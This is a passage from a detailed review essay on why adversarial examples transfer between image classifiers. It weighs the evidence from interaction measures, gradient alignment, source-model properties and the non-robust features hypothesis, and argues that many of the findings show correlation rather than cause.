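| Feature importance attack | Disrupts features that remain important when parts of the image are hidden | Argument that hiding pixels destroys complex interactions |

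All the proofs assume a cross-entropy loss, replace it with its second-order approximation, ignore clipping and sign operations, and assume that the perturbation barely changes which units in the network are active.

The last assumption creates a gap between the proofs and the 2020 measurements. The networks in these experiments mostly use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If the same units stay active, the network's scores are linear in the pixels. The loss still has interactions then, because it turns the scores into probabilities. But the margin, which the 2020 paper used as the value of a coalition, would have none unless the strongest wrong label changed. The measured interactions must therefore come largely from effects the proofs leave out. SGM's average of −0.012 is an example of this gap, since the 2022 paper proves that the total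 interaction in the loss cannot be negative.

The last argument in the table depends on the order of an interaction, which is the number of other players in the context. In the three-pixel example, a and b have an interaction of 1 at order zero and 0 at order one. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacks mainly change high-order interactions, which involve many pixels at once. They treated the image's own pixels as the players and either kept them or replaced them with average values, so their result does not directly measure interactions within a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to perturbations and report that high-order interactions make up most of the attack's effect but transfer less well than low-order ones.

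Zhang and colleagues say an explanation of transfer should reveal a mechanism common to many methods, identify parts of those methods that work against transfer, and lead to better attacks. They argue that interactions meet all three requirements. They report that removing components that sometimes raise interactions usually improved existing methods further, and they point to the interaction penalty as a new attack. On this basis they call lower interaction the "essential reason" for better transfer, though elsewhere they say it may be a common factor "to some extent". However, a quantity that closely correlates with transfer without causing it could meet the same requirements.

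The proofs also do not cover attacks that shift, resize or pad the image before computing gradients, although the paper's survey includes them. Random transformations are central to L2T and OPS, which transferred well in the 2026 benchmark. The paper reports that adversarially trained source models produce lower interactions than ordinary ones. This fits the success of slightly robust sources but does not explain why transfer falls again when the training budget becomes large.

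### Uses of the measure since 2023

Later work has used the correlation as a premise. *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (2024) presents an attack on models that connect images with text. It derives a lower interaction for its perturbations than for an earlier attack's and infers that they will transfer better. It also cites follow-up work as confirming the negative correlation. *SwitchPatch* (2025) includes the interaction index in its theoretical analysis of patches that an attacker places in a physical scene.

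The index also has uses outside transfer. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) applies it to ordinary images to find groups of pixels that together have a large effect on a classifier's confidence. Its method restricts the contexts, so the number of model evaluations grows only with the square of the number of players.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) studied simple classifiers, including decision trees, and compared each feature's Shapley value with its role in adversarial examples that change as few features as possible. The ranking by Shapley value did not correlate with the features changed in those examples. A fair division of a model's output among its inputs therefore need not identify the inputs that an attacker would change. This does not contradict the negative correlation, which concerns interactions within a perturbation.

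## The argument that these findings show correlation, not cause

Several authors object that correlations between transfer and boundaries, gradients or interactions do not establish why adversarial examples transfer. The measured property may need explaining as much as transfer does, or it may have no effect on transfer.

### Who objects, and to what

Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, accept that separately trained networks have correlated decision boundaries and that their adversarial regions often overlap. But they argue that this doesn't explain why networks with entirely different parameters or architectures develop correlated boundaries.

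Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, call the earlier explanations "ad hoc". They say each makes sense in its own setting, but nobody knows whether the explanations agree with one another. They describe boundary similarity as a self-evident explanation that is hard to define and even harder to connect with success rates. They also think it contradicts an experiment by Papernot and others, in which examples made on an inaccurate source model still fooled the target fairly often. This last objection seems weaker than the rest, because a source model can mislabel many photographs and still have a boundary close to the target's around the photographs where the attack works. Transfer needs only this local agreement.

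Some attack designers admit a similar gap. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) lists as a limitation that its link between flatness and transfer is experimental, with no theoretical analysis. Zheng and colleagues later supplied a bound, but it takes the similarity between source and target models as given. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) states that a series of earlier attacks improved transfer without clearly explaining why.

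Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) make the most explicit statement about causation in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, a large study of commercial services. They warn that, with one exception, their results show correlation, not causation.

None of these authors argues in full that the gradient and interaction results show only correlation, but their points suggest such an argument. Training on similar data by similar methods probably makes networks alike in many ways, including their decision boundaries, gradients and activations. Almost any measure of likeness would then correlate with transfer, even one that has no influence on it. Some measures correlate with transfer because they are nearly the same thing as transfer. A successful attack also usually differs from a weaker one in several ways, and any of them will look like the reason for its success. We should therefore expect a strong correlation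 whether or not the measured property affects transfer.

### Why gradients and interactions raise different problems

For a small ℓ2 step, the cosine between two models' gradients equals the fraction of a direct attack's increase in loss that a transferred attack achieves. Explaining transfer by gradient alignment therefore comes close to restating that examples transfer. Alignment could still be a step in the causal process that produces transfer.

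Suppose two linear classifiers both rely on a fine texture common in photographs of cats, and each also relies on a pattern of its own. The source's gradient is (3, 4, 0) and the target's is (3, 0, 4), where the components are the strengths along the texture, the source's own pattern and the target's own pattern. Both gradients have length 5 and their cosine is 9/25, so a step along the source's gradient raises the target's loss 36% as much as an equally long step along the target's own gradient. The shared texture causes both the alignment and the transfer.

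Removing the alignment while keeping the texture shows whether alignment matters. If the target responds to the source's own pattern in the opposite sense, so that its gradient becomes (3, −2.25, 3.31), the gradient's length is still about 5 and the target relies on the texture as much as before. But the dot product with the source's gradient is now 9 − 9 = 0, so the source's perturbation no longer raises the target's loss. In this example, the texture causes transfer only through alignment, which makes alignment a mediator. Why two separately trained networks would learn the same texture remains unexplained.

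The objection about interactions is more serious. Wang and colleagues compute the average interaction on the source model, but the target model receives only the altered image. Once an attacker has fixed that image, nothing in the source model can affect the target's answer. Low interaction can therefore help only by leading the attacker to a different perturbation, and it remains to be explained why that perturbation works on the target.

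The cause could be something separate from interaction. Suppose an attacker can move an image a distance a in a direction that both the source and target models respond to, and a distance b in a perpendicular direction that only the source responds to, with a² + b² = 1. The source's loss rises by a + b + b², where the b² term comes from pixels that reinforce one another. The target's loss rises by only a. The total interaction on the source, δᵀHδ, is 2b².

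The strongest attack on the source has a ≈ 0.33 and b ≈ 0.95. Its interaction is 1.79, and it raises the target's loss by 0.33. Subtracting half the interaction from the attacker's objective cancels the b² term, so the attacker maximises a + b, and the best choice is a = b ≈ 0.71. The interaction then falls to 1.00, and the increase in the target's loss more than doubles, to 0.71.

If we tried penalties of many strengths, interaction and transfer would show a strong negative correlation, and the penalty would improve transfer. But the target does not respond to the pixels that interact. Its loss would rise because the attacker put more of the perturbation budget into the shared direction.

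The result reverses if the source and target share the curved direction, so that the target's loss rises by b. The same penalty then reduces the gain on the target from 0.95 to 0.71. Whether low interaction helps therefore depends on whether the strongly curved directions are specific to the source, and the measured correlations suggest that in real networks they often are. If so, low interaction results from using shared directions, and explaining transfer requires explaining why the networks share them.

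### Other common causes

The correlation between smoothness and transfer could arise in a similar way. Slightly robust source models may transfer well because they use different image features, and their smoother losses may be only a side effect.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* provides some support for this possibility. Its adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive to similar parts of the image, and plain projected gradient descent transferred between them about as well as OPS, the strongest transfer attack in the comparison. Robust training could be a common cause of smoothness, similar sensitivity and transfer. It could also increase transfer by making the classifiers sensitive to similar parts of the image, and the comparison doesn't distinguish these two explanations.

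Image difficulty may be another confounder. Mao and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred better when they were made from photographs the source model already misclassified. Such photographs probably lie close to many models' decision boundaries. Any property that varies with difficulty will therefore correlate with transfer across a set of images. Katzir and Elovici's results also suggest that the image matters, since transfer rates differed much more between images than between examples made from the same image. Wang and colleagues' correlation avoids this problem because each data point is an average over the same test images.

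The rival explanations may also overlap. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* treats three of them (decision boundaries, fragile features and correlated features) as claims that transfer fails when the models' internal geometry is misaligned. If that is right, a correlation that supports one of these explanations is only weak evidence against the other two.

### Network similarity as a predictor

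If similar networks are vulnerable to the same perturbations, a direct measure of similarity should predict transfer. Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested this in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, using 20 convolutional networks and 14 attacks, counting targeted and untargeted versions separately. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, this method tabulates how similar the activations are for every pair of images in a set, then compares the two networks' tables. A score of 1 means the tables match perfectly.

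They calculated four kinds of correlation coefficient for each source network and attack. Some were high when the source was AlexNet, a VGG network or a DenseNet. ResNet and RegNet sources showed no correlation, and no attack had a consistent correlation across all the sources. Even the high values may mean little, because two gradient attacks from AlexNet had some of the highest coefficients even though their success rates differed by only seven percentage points between targets. A second similarity score, which compared only layers at about the same relative depth, showed no clearer pattern.

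This is weak evidence against the similarity hypothesis, because the similarity scores hardly varied. They ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. CKA also gives each pair of networks a single score, so it cannot explain why transfer is stronger in one direction than the other.

The success rates are also odd. Most of the attacks transferred about 90% of the time or more, but attacks succeeded only 87% of the time on the network they were made for. Targeted projected gradient descent transferred more often (75%) than the untargeted version (46%), the reverse of what most studies find. The success measure may include errors that the attacks did not cause.

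Klause and Bunzel then trained a decision tree to predict the transfer rates. For targeted black-box attacks, which use a model's answers but not its gradients, 96% of the predictions were within one percentage point of the true rate. For targeted attacks that do use gradients, the figure was about 3%. The researchers could not find the reason for the accurate predictions.

The tree may be predicting transfer rates from the number of layers in each network rather than from similarity. It received both, and the layer count nearly identifies the network. If a target fails at about the same rate whatever the source, the tree can learn that rate from the target's layer count. SqueezeNet and MNASNet had the highest CKA score of any pair but one of the lowest transfer rates for these attacks, which suggests that similarity is a poor guide here. Training the tree without the similarity scores would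 show whether they contribute anything.

### Tests on commercial services

Mao and colleagues attacked image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu without knowing how the companies had built or trained their models. They varied the source model's architecture, depth, pretraining and training images, and used nine attacks. This gave 180 settings, which they applied to 200 photographs of objects and 200 of faces. The face test required gender classification, which Google did not offer, so they ran it only on the other three services.

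The services return several labels for each image, each with a confidence score. The researchers therefore listed by hand the labels that would count as correct for each object, and counted an attack as successful if none of them appeared with enough confidence. With ResNet source models, the average share of all the adversarial examples sent that succeeded for objects was 23.2% on Google's service, 19.3% on Baidu's, 7.1% on Amazon's and 6.4% on Alibaba's.

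In a linear regression, the identity of the service alone accounted for 64.5% of the variance in the success rate. Adding the source model's pretraining and training data raised this only to 65.6%, while adding the choice of attack raised it to 89.9%. The source model's depth added nothing. These percentages depend on how much the options for each factor differed, though, and the three ResNets were more alike than the four companies' services or the nine attacks.

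Pretraining made the sources roughly five percentage points more accurate. Yet on objects it lowered the untargeted success rate by 1.8 points, while raising the rate at which the service returned the source's wrong label by 2.0 points. On faces it raised the success rates for both men and women. Mao and colleagues argue that both object rates should have risen if pretraining made the source more similar to the target, and fallen if it made the source less similar. They conclude that similarity between models is not a well-defined concept. The result does count against a single similarity score, but a source could match the target well in the direction of one wrong class and badly at the edge of the correct one, and they suggest a similar explanation themselves.

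Their study also covers a property that, as researchers had measured it, cannot be a cause. An earlier study had found that examples transfer somewhat better when the wrong label leads by a wider margin in the source's scores. But multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes that margin ten times as wide without changing any label. On the commercial services, the margin between the probabilities, which rescaling affects much less, predicted success (p = 0.002), while the raw margin did not clearly do so (p = 0.303).

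Wang and colleagues calculate their interactions from the same kind of scores, so the interactions have the same weakness. Multiplying the scores by ten also multiplies the interactions by ten. The researchers avoid this problem by computing the correlation separately for each pair of networks, but raw interaction values are still unsuitable for comparing different source models.

Mao and colleagues call only one of their experiments causal, and it concerns the size of the perturbation. The success rate correlated with the ℓ2 norm at more than 0.8 but with the ℓ∞ norm at no more than 0.41. To test whether the ℓ2 norm itself matters, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, which gives the largest ℓ2 norm possible for an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1. They drew up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the source model. The patterns were made without gradients, yet they succeeded 39.1%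 of the time on Google's service, 36.7% on Baidu's, 25.4% on Alibaba's and 16.5% on Amazon's.

This is good evidence that larger perturbations cause more errors, but weaker evidence about transfer. A change of 0.1 in every pixel value is more than one and a half times the usual limit of 16/255, and noise that strong might damage the image for any classifier. A comparison with random patterns that had failed to fool the source would show whether fooling the source made any difference.

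### Conflicting advice about source models

A property that causes transfer should have a reasonably stable effect across studies. Zhang and colleagues pointed out in their study of slightly robust sources that the findings on source models are not very stable.

| Property of the source | One finding | A conflicting finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity | Less complex sources transfer better (Demontis and colleagues) | A middle depth is best, with VGG-16 about 8 points ahead of VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19 (Mao and colleagues) |
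| Adversarial training | No strong correlation with success on commercial services (Mao and colleagues) | A small training budget helps and a large one hurts (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Data augmentation | No strong correlation with success on commercial services (Mao and colleagues) | It generally reduces transfer, especially when strong (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Accuracy on new images | More accurate sources can transfer better (an earlier study) | The augmentations that gave the best accuracy transferred worst (Zhang and colleagues) |

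Some of these conflicts arise because the studies use "complexity" differently. Demontis and colleagues changed complexity mainly through regularisation and judged it by the size of the gradients and the variability of the loss. Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters. They note that the most complex source in the earlier study was a network with two hidden layers, and that such a network reaches only about 15% accuracy on their ten-class object task. A simple model that has barely learned the task is not a useful source. When Mao and colleagues tested gradient size on their own models, they confirmed Demontis and colleagues' conclusion.

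The advantage of VGG-16 may also be less general than it seems. The description suggests that each depth had only one network, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training. On the services, the three ResNet depths performed equally well for objects, and ResNet-50 did about two points worse than ResNet-18 for faces.

Adversarial training may increase transfer at first and then reduce it as the training budget grows, so a study that tests only one budget may well find no effect. Accuracy is probably a poor predictor of transfer because different methods raise it in different ways. For example, an augmentation can improve accuracy while making the source's gradients less similar to the target's.

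The conflicts show that a correlation found with one set of training methods may disappear or change sign with another. They do not refute the gradient account, which can explain several of them if each training method affects smoothness and alignment differently.

### What the interventions changed

Supporters of the gradient account can reply that a mediator is still a cause. Someone who wants to protect an ensemble does not need to know where the gradient alignment came from, provided they can remove it. But this reply works only if alignment is a step in the process that produces transfer, and the interventions have to show that it is.

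The experiments in *TRS* show that penalising both the cosine similarity between the networks' gradients and the length of those gradients reduces transfer, but they do not show how much of the reduction comes from changing alignment. Penalising the cosine similarity alone failed against multi-step attacks, and penalising gradient length also made the networks less sensitive to perturbations in general.

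Regularising only the source model avoids this difficulty because the target stays the same. Zhang and colleagues' input-gradient penalty raised transfer while leaving the average cosine almost unchanged, which suggests that smoothness caused the increase. But retraining the whole network with the penalty may also have changed the features it used and the alignment of its gradients later in the attack. Other methods, such as sharpness-aware minimisation, changed both smoothness and the measured cosine, which makes their effects even harder to separate.

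The interaction penalty is in one respect the cleanest of these interventions, because it changes only the perturbation and neither model. The large gains show that perturbations that transfer better exist within the same budget and that the penalty helps to find them. They don't show that weak interaction causes the transfer, since the penalty also rewards perturbations that fool the source model when only partly applied. In the example with two directions, a penalty worked even though interaction had no effect on the target model.

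In a second kind of intervention, Zhang and colleagues' paper on twelve attacks removed components that could raise interactions, and transfer usually improved. The theory had predicted this, which makes a coincidence less likely. But each component also did other things. If a component fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of the source model, removing it would improve transfer whether or not interactions themselves reduce transfer.

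Low interaction is not enough by itself to make a perturbation transfer. Wang and colleagues report that multi-step perturbations usually have larger interactions than random noise of the same size, but small random noise is a much weaker attack. At most, low interaction helps a perturbation transfer when it already has some adversarial effect.

Wiedeman and Wang also intervened by training pairs of networks to have uncorrelated features, which reduced transfer between them. They say the networks may have learned to rely on different fragile features of the data. If so, the experiment changed two of the proposed causes at once.

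### Tests for a causal claim

A researcher who claims that a factor causes transfer should be able to change it without changing the other possible causes. For gradient alignment, this would mean varying the cosine between the networks' gradients throughout the region an attack can reach, while keeping their accuracy, gradient lengths and curvature about the same. This might be possible only in small models. Research on superposition has the same problem. Stevinson and colleagues could control superposition precisely in synthetic settings, but they acknowledge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that nobody can intervene on it alone in real models.

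To test whether interactions affect transfer, an experimenter could start by comparing perturbations of the same image that have the same size and the same effect on the source model. Mądry and colleagues' random restarts produce many perturbations that have nearly equal losses but point in very different directions. The experimenter could sort these by interaction and test each group on other models. This would rule out size and effect on the source model as explanations for any difference in transfer, but the groups might still differ in how much they use directions that the models share.

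A more decisive experiment would train two models to share a feature that an attacker can exploit only by changing several pixels together. If weak interaction itself helps transfer, penalising interactions should still increase transfer between the two models. If weak interaction only correlates with transfer, the penalty should reduce transfer, as it does when two models share the curved direction.

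Transfer should also respond to the change in the predicted direction. If weaker interactions improve transfer, rewarding interactions at the same perturbation size should reduce it. If smoothness is the cause, making a source smoother should keep improving transfer unless some other measured factor gets worse. Zhang and colleagues' account of heavy adversarial training broadly meets this requirement, because alignment fell while smoothness levelled off. Testing it properly would require restoring alignment in a heavily trained source and checking whether transfer recovers.

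The effect should also hold for models and images that were not used to find it. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, list ten explanations of transfer and argue that researchers tested most of them with large perturbations, small networks or undefended targets. They recommend limiting perturbations to 4/255 on ImageNet and testing on targets with strong defences. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target used a form of adversarial training from 2020. No property of the source model or the perturbation alone can explain that drop, because the defence changed the target. Robust source models raised the success rate by 6.49 percentage points on average, which also suggests that the match between source and target matters.

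Experiments also need to vary the attack, because the factor that appears most important can depend on which attack is used. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* compares pairs of detectors that share an architecture, pretraining or training data with pairs that do not, while matching the other characteristics. Its 60 detectors allow much better control than a collection of ready-made networks. Sharing an architecture had the largest effect under one attack, while sharing pretraining had the largest effect under the other.

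## The view that models learn the same fragile features from the data

Aligned gradients and nearby boundaries do not explain why two separately trained networks would respond to the same faint patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the training data. They argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but go unnoticed by people, and that a network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns like any others. Two networks trained on data from the same source will probably learn similar patterns, so a perturbation that reverses one of them should mislead both networks.

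### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1:

- A feature is **useful** if the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ > 0, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label.
- It is **robust** if the average of the smallest value of y·f(x + δ), over all allowed perturbations δ, is still at least some γ > 0.
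- It is **useful but non-robust** if it is useful on clean images but this worst-case average is negative.

Suppose an image consists of only two numbers. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After scaling, the first feature has a usefulness of 0.71 and the second 0.89, so the second predicts the class better despite its smaller values. An attacker who can move the image by 0.2 reduces the first feature's usefulness to 0.57 and the second's to −0.89, which means the second feature now points to the wrong class.

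Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this for two bell-shaped classes with means ±μ and the same covariance Σ, where the best classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ. In the example, the weights are 1 and 40. The average cat scores 1 + 4 = 5, and lowering the second number by 0.2 takes the score to −3. Two classifiers trained on separate large samples would estimate almost the same weights, so this change would make both misclassify the average cat. Their gradients would also be nearly parallel, but only because the samples came from the same distribution.

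Adversarial training changes the weights. For small budgets, Ilyas and colleagues prove that it keeps the means but replaces each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where 1/λ grows with the training budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, the weights in the example become about 0.84 and 0.85, so the fragile feature loses most of its influence. An attack of length 0.2 on this robust classifier still takes the ordinary classifier's score from 5 to −0.85. The attack on the ordinary classifier only takes the robust one's score from 0.92 to 0.75. Transfer is therefore stronger in one direction than the other even though both classifiers use the same two features.

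### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. Using projected gradient descent, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a normally trained ResNet-50 would assign it to a chosen wrong class. They limited each change to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, which is about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the image. They then relabeled the altered image as the wrong class.

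In one version, the new class was random. In the other, each class was replaced by the next one in the list, so a perturbed photograph of a cat was labelled "deer" and a perturbed photograph of a bird was labelled "cat". A new network trained on the second version therefore learns the label "cat" only from photographs of birds, each with a faint perturbation that makes the first network classify it as a cat.

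The team tested the new networks on unperturbed images with their correct labels. They also repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet categories into nine classes such as dogs and insects.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random new label | 63.3 | 87.9 |
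| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would be right 10% or 11% of the time. If the perturbations had exploited quirks of the first network unrelated to real cats, a network trained on them could not have recognised real cats.

A control experiment supports this reading. The team made the next-class images with an adversarially trained network, which such small perturbations rarely fool. A new network trained on these images gave the original label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time, so it had learned to call cats "deer". A network trained on images made with the ordinary network gave the original label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time.

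Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether visible features could explain the result. Random labels are unrelated to what the picture shows, but an attack towards "cat" makes each image very slightly more cat-like even in its robust features, and a network could learn from that. Goh took ten provably robust features from a linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on only those. It reached 23.5% accuracy on normal images after training on the random-label set, but only 6.81%, which is below chance, after training on the next-class set. He compared the 23.5% with a total of 88% from Restricted ImageNet. His features came from CIFAR-10, where the total was 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since more complex robust features might leak more. The next-class experiment is therefore much stronger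 evidence than the random-label one.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network might be learning a copy of the first, a process called distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. They said that if it copies the first one's features, that is their own hypothesis. The reply is fair, but the experiment doesn't fully explain transfer. The second network learned the first one's fragile features from images that had been altered, using the first network, to contain them. The experiment doesn't show that it would have learned the same features from ordinary photographs.

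The definition of non-robust features is less convincing than the experiment. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. One can add to any robust feature a term that is zero on all natural images but changes sharply right beside them. The sum has the same values on the data, so it is just as useful, yet a tiny perturbation can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such combinations, but point out that these could not have produced their results. An attack would change only the added term, which carries no information about real cats, so a network trained on the perturbed images would not recognise them.

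Researchers have also looked for these features in other data. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes the claim in its title using a slightly stricter definition, under which a perturbed feature must correlate with some other class, not merely lose its correlation with the right one. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports a set of unaltered test images on which robust models do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features. If that is right, these features can mislead a network without any attack.

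### Accuracy against transfer rate

Ilyas and colleagues tried to link learnability to transfer by comparing five architectures. They trained each one on the next-class images made with ResNet-50 and recorded its accuracy on normal test images. They also trained each one in the ordinary way and measured how often adversarial examples from ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that learned more from the next-class images were also fooled more often. The same pattern appeared when they counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong class.

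They read this as support for the view that transfer arises when networks learn similar fragile features. But the plot shows only a correlation across five points. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 for any reason might both learn well from its adversarial examples and be easy to fool with them.

The two measurements are also nearly the reverse of each other, since one trains a network on perturbed images and tests it on clean ones, while the other trains on clean images and tests on perturbed ones. In the targeted version, success in either direction means the network associates the perturbation with real images of the target class. We would therefore expect the two measurements to be correlated. The plot still rules out some possibilities, such as an architecture that is easy to fool with ResNet-50's perturbations but cannot learn anything from them, but it does not show what makes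 an architecture score high on both.

Changing the features while keeping the architectures would give better evidence, and Tramèr and colleagues had in effect already done this. They added a two-pixel pattern, which only one of their two models could use, to images of 3s and 7s, and transfer disappeared. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, the pattern was a useful, non-robust feature that the models did not share. Ilyas and colleagues similarly interpret the overlapping adversarial directions that Tramèr and colleagues found as directions along which both models use the same fragile features.

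### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

Nakkiran set out to make adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, f, and ten more from different random starting weights, f₁ to f₁₀. An ordinary targeted attack lowers f's loss for the target class t. His attack lowers

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class. The second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct class, y. He then tested the resulting examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 and counted a transfer only if that network predicted the same target class.

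| Attack | Success on the attacked network (%) | Transfer to a new network (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6 | 52.1 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3 | 1.7 |

He then repeated the next-class experiment. A network trained on ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial examples classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly. A network trained on his examples classified 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label. Like the network in the control experiment, it had learned to give the visible object the wrong label.

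The low transfer rate is less surprising than it looks, because the attack optimises against transfer. The new network had the same architecture and training data as the ten that the attack was designed not to fool, so it was likely to behave as they did. The result does show that, for nearly every image, a perturbation within the usual size limit can exploit a weakness peculiar to one network.

Exactly what Nakkiran's method removes is less clear. The second term penalises anything that would lower the other ten networks' confidence in the correct class, whether it is a real feature of the data or a quirk that all ResNet-18s share. In the training runs, ordinary perturbations taught a new network something about real images and Nakkiran's did not, so at least part of what he removed was useful. But his attack also favours perturbations that make the other networks more confident in the correct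 class, so it may strengthen the original class's features. That would make the shifted labels easier to learn and could exaggerate the failure. A perturbation that left the ten networks' scores unchanged would be a better test.

Nakkiran concludes that some adversarial examples are features and others are bugs, depending on how the attacker finds them. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause some adversarial examples. They think his result strengthens the link between these features and transfer, because the examples that do not transfer are also the ones a network cannot learn from. When they added his dataset to their plot, it fell on the trend line, as their hypothesis predicts, though this would also be expected from the near-symmetry of the two measurements.

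They also point out that their next-class network's predictions followed the fragile features more often than the visible ones (43.7% versus 16.2%). The reverse happened in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version with ordinary adversarial examples, where the network predicted the shifted label, which matches the visible features, more often (40.4%) than the correct one (23.7%).

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced both experiments and found another difference between the two kinds of example. They applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes like those used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original label. The perturbations that work on only one network are apparently so finely tuned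 that moving the image slightly breaks them.

Crawford and colleagues then estimated how common these bugs are in ordinary attacks. They trained four more networks with the same architecture and compared their average prediction before and after the perturbation. They counted an example as a bug if this prediction hardly changed, and as using features of the data if it changed as much as it would between clean images of the two classes. With small budgets, a sizeable share of adversarial examples were bugs, while with larger ones most used features. This classification cannot test whether features cause transfer, because it uses transfer to the four networks as the sign that an example uses features, so the test with flips and crops is a more independent check.

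### A shared flaw need not be a useful feature

So far, the examples that transferred were also the ones that taught a network something. Chen and Liu offer a mathematical theory in which this need not be so. They assume that natural images lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images, and that any two images from different classes are at least 2λ apart. The attacker's budget δ is no larger than λ. They also assume that every classifier is a product of two parts:

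f(x) = f_b(x) · φ(x)

The sign of f gives the label. The first part, f_b, is positive near the examples of one class and negative near those of the other. The second depends only on the distance d from x to the surface of natural images:

φ(x) = (r − d) / (r + d)

For points on the surface, d is 0 and φ is 1, so f_b alone decides the label. Beyond a distance r from the surface, φ is negative and reverses the label. With r = 0.05, for example, a perturbation that moves a cat image 0.08 away from the surface gives φ = −0.03/0.13, or about −0.23, and the classifier labels it a dog.

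Their main theorem covers a source and a target with the same φ, where r is less than δ. It states that, for any natural image in the regions the source has learned to classify, every adversarial example of the source also fools the target. This is because the classes are so far apart that a perturbation within the budget cannot change the sign of f_b in either model. The perturbation can change the label only through φ, which is the same in both models.

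The theorem holds even if the source model is inaccurate. Suppose the source labels an image of a cat "dog" and the target correctly labels it "cat". Moving the image off the surface changes the source's label to "cat" and the target's to "dog". Chen and Liu count this as transfer because both labels change. They suggest this is why Papernot and others could attack a target with examples from a poor source model.

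This argument depends almost entirely on the shared φ, and the theory does not explain why separately trained networks would have the same one. Chen and Liu also construct models with different multipliers, whose adversarial examples do not transfer under certain conditions. They prove a weaker version of the theorem for ReLU networks that approximate the two classifiers to within 0.1 or better. At 0.1, it guarantees only that the product of the target's outputs before and after the attack is at most 0.262, so the product can still be positive, which means the label has not changed. Their limit on the network's parameter count also grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

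Chen and Liu connect φ with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, but unlike those features, φ does not help to tell cats from dogs, because it is always 1 on natural images. It is a flaw that the models share, and in Ilyas and colleagues' terms it would be a bug. Such a bug could transfer perfectly, but it would not explain how a network learns to recognise real cats by training on perturbed birds. Transfer alone therefore does not prove that a perturbation uses predictive features, and the training experiments are needed to show that.

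### Models that make different mistakes

If two networks share a fragile feature, they might be expected to make the same mistake when an attacker reverses it. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) found that when the target is fooled, it most often chooses the same wrong class as the source, but in a substantial share of cases it chooses a different one.

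Their explanation is that two networks can respond to the same non-robust features but use them differently. Suppose a perturbation adds a faint striped texture to a photograph of a horse. If one network learned that texture mostly from tigers and the other mostly from zebras, the first would label the horse a tiger and the second a zebra. This would also help explain why targeted examples transfer less often than untargeted ones.

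Two models could plausibly use the same feature in different ways, but allowing for this makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Features that both models use in the same way would explain identical mistakes, features that they use differently would explain different mistakes, and features that only one model uses would explain attacks that fail to transfer. To predict which of these will happen, researchers would have to measure how each model uses a feature before they try the attack.

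### Different ways of learning from the same images

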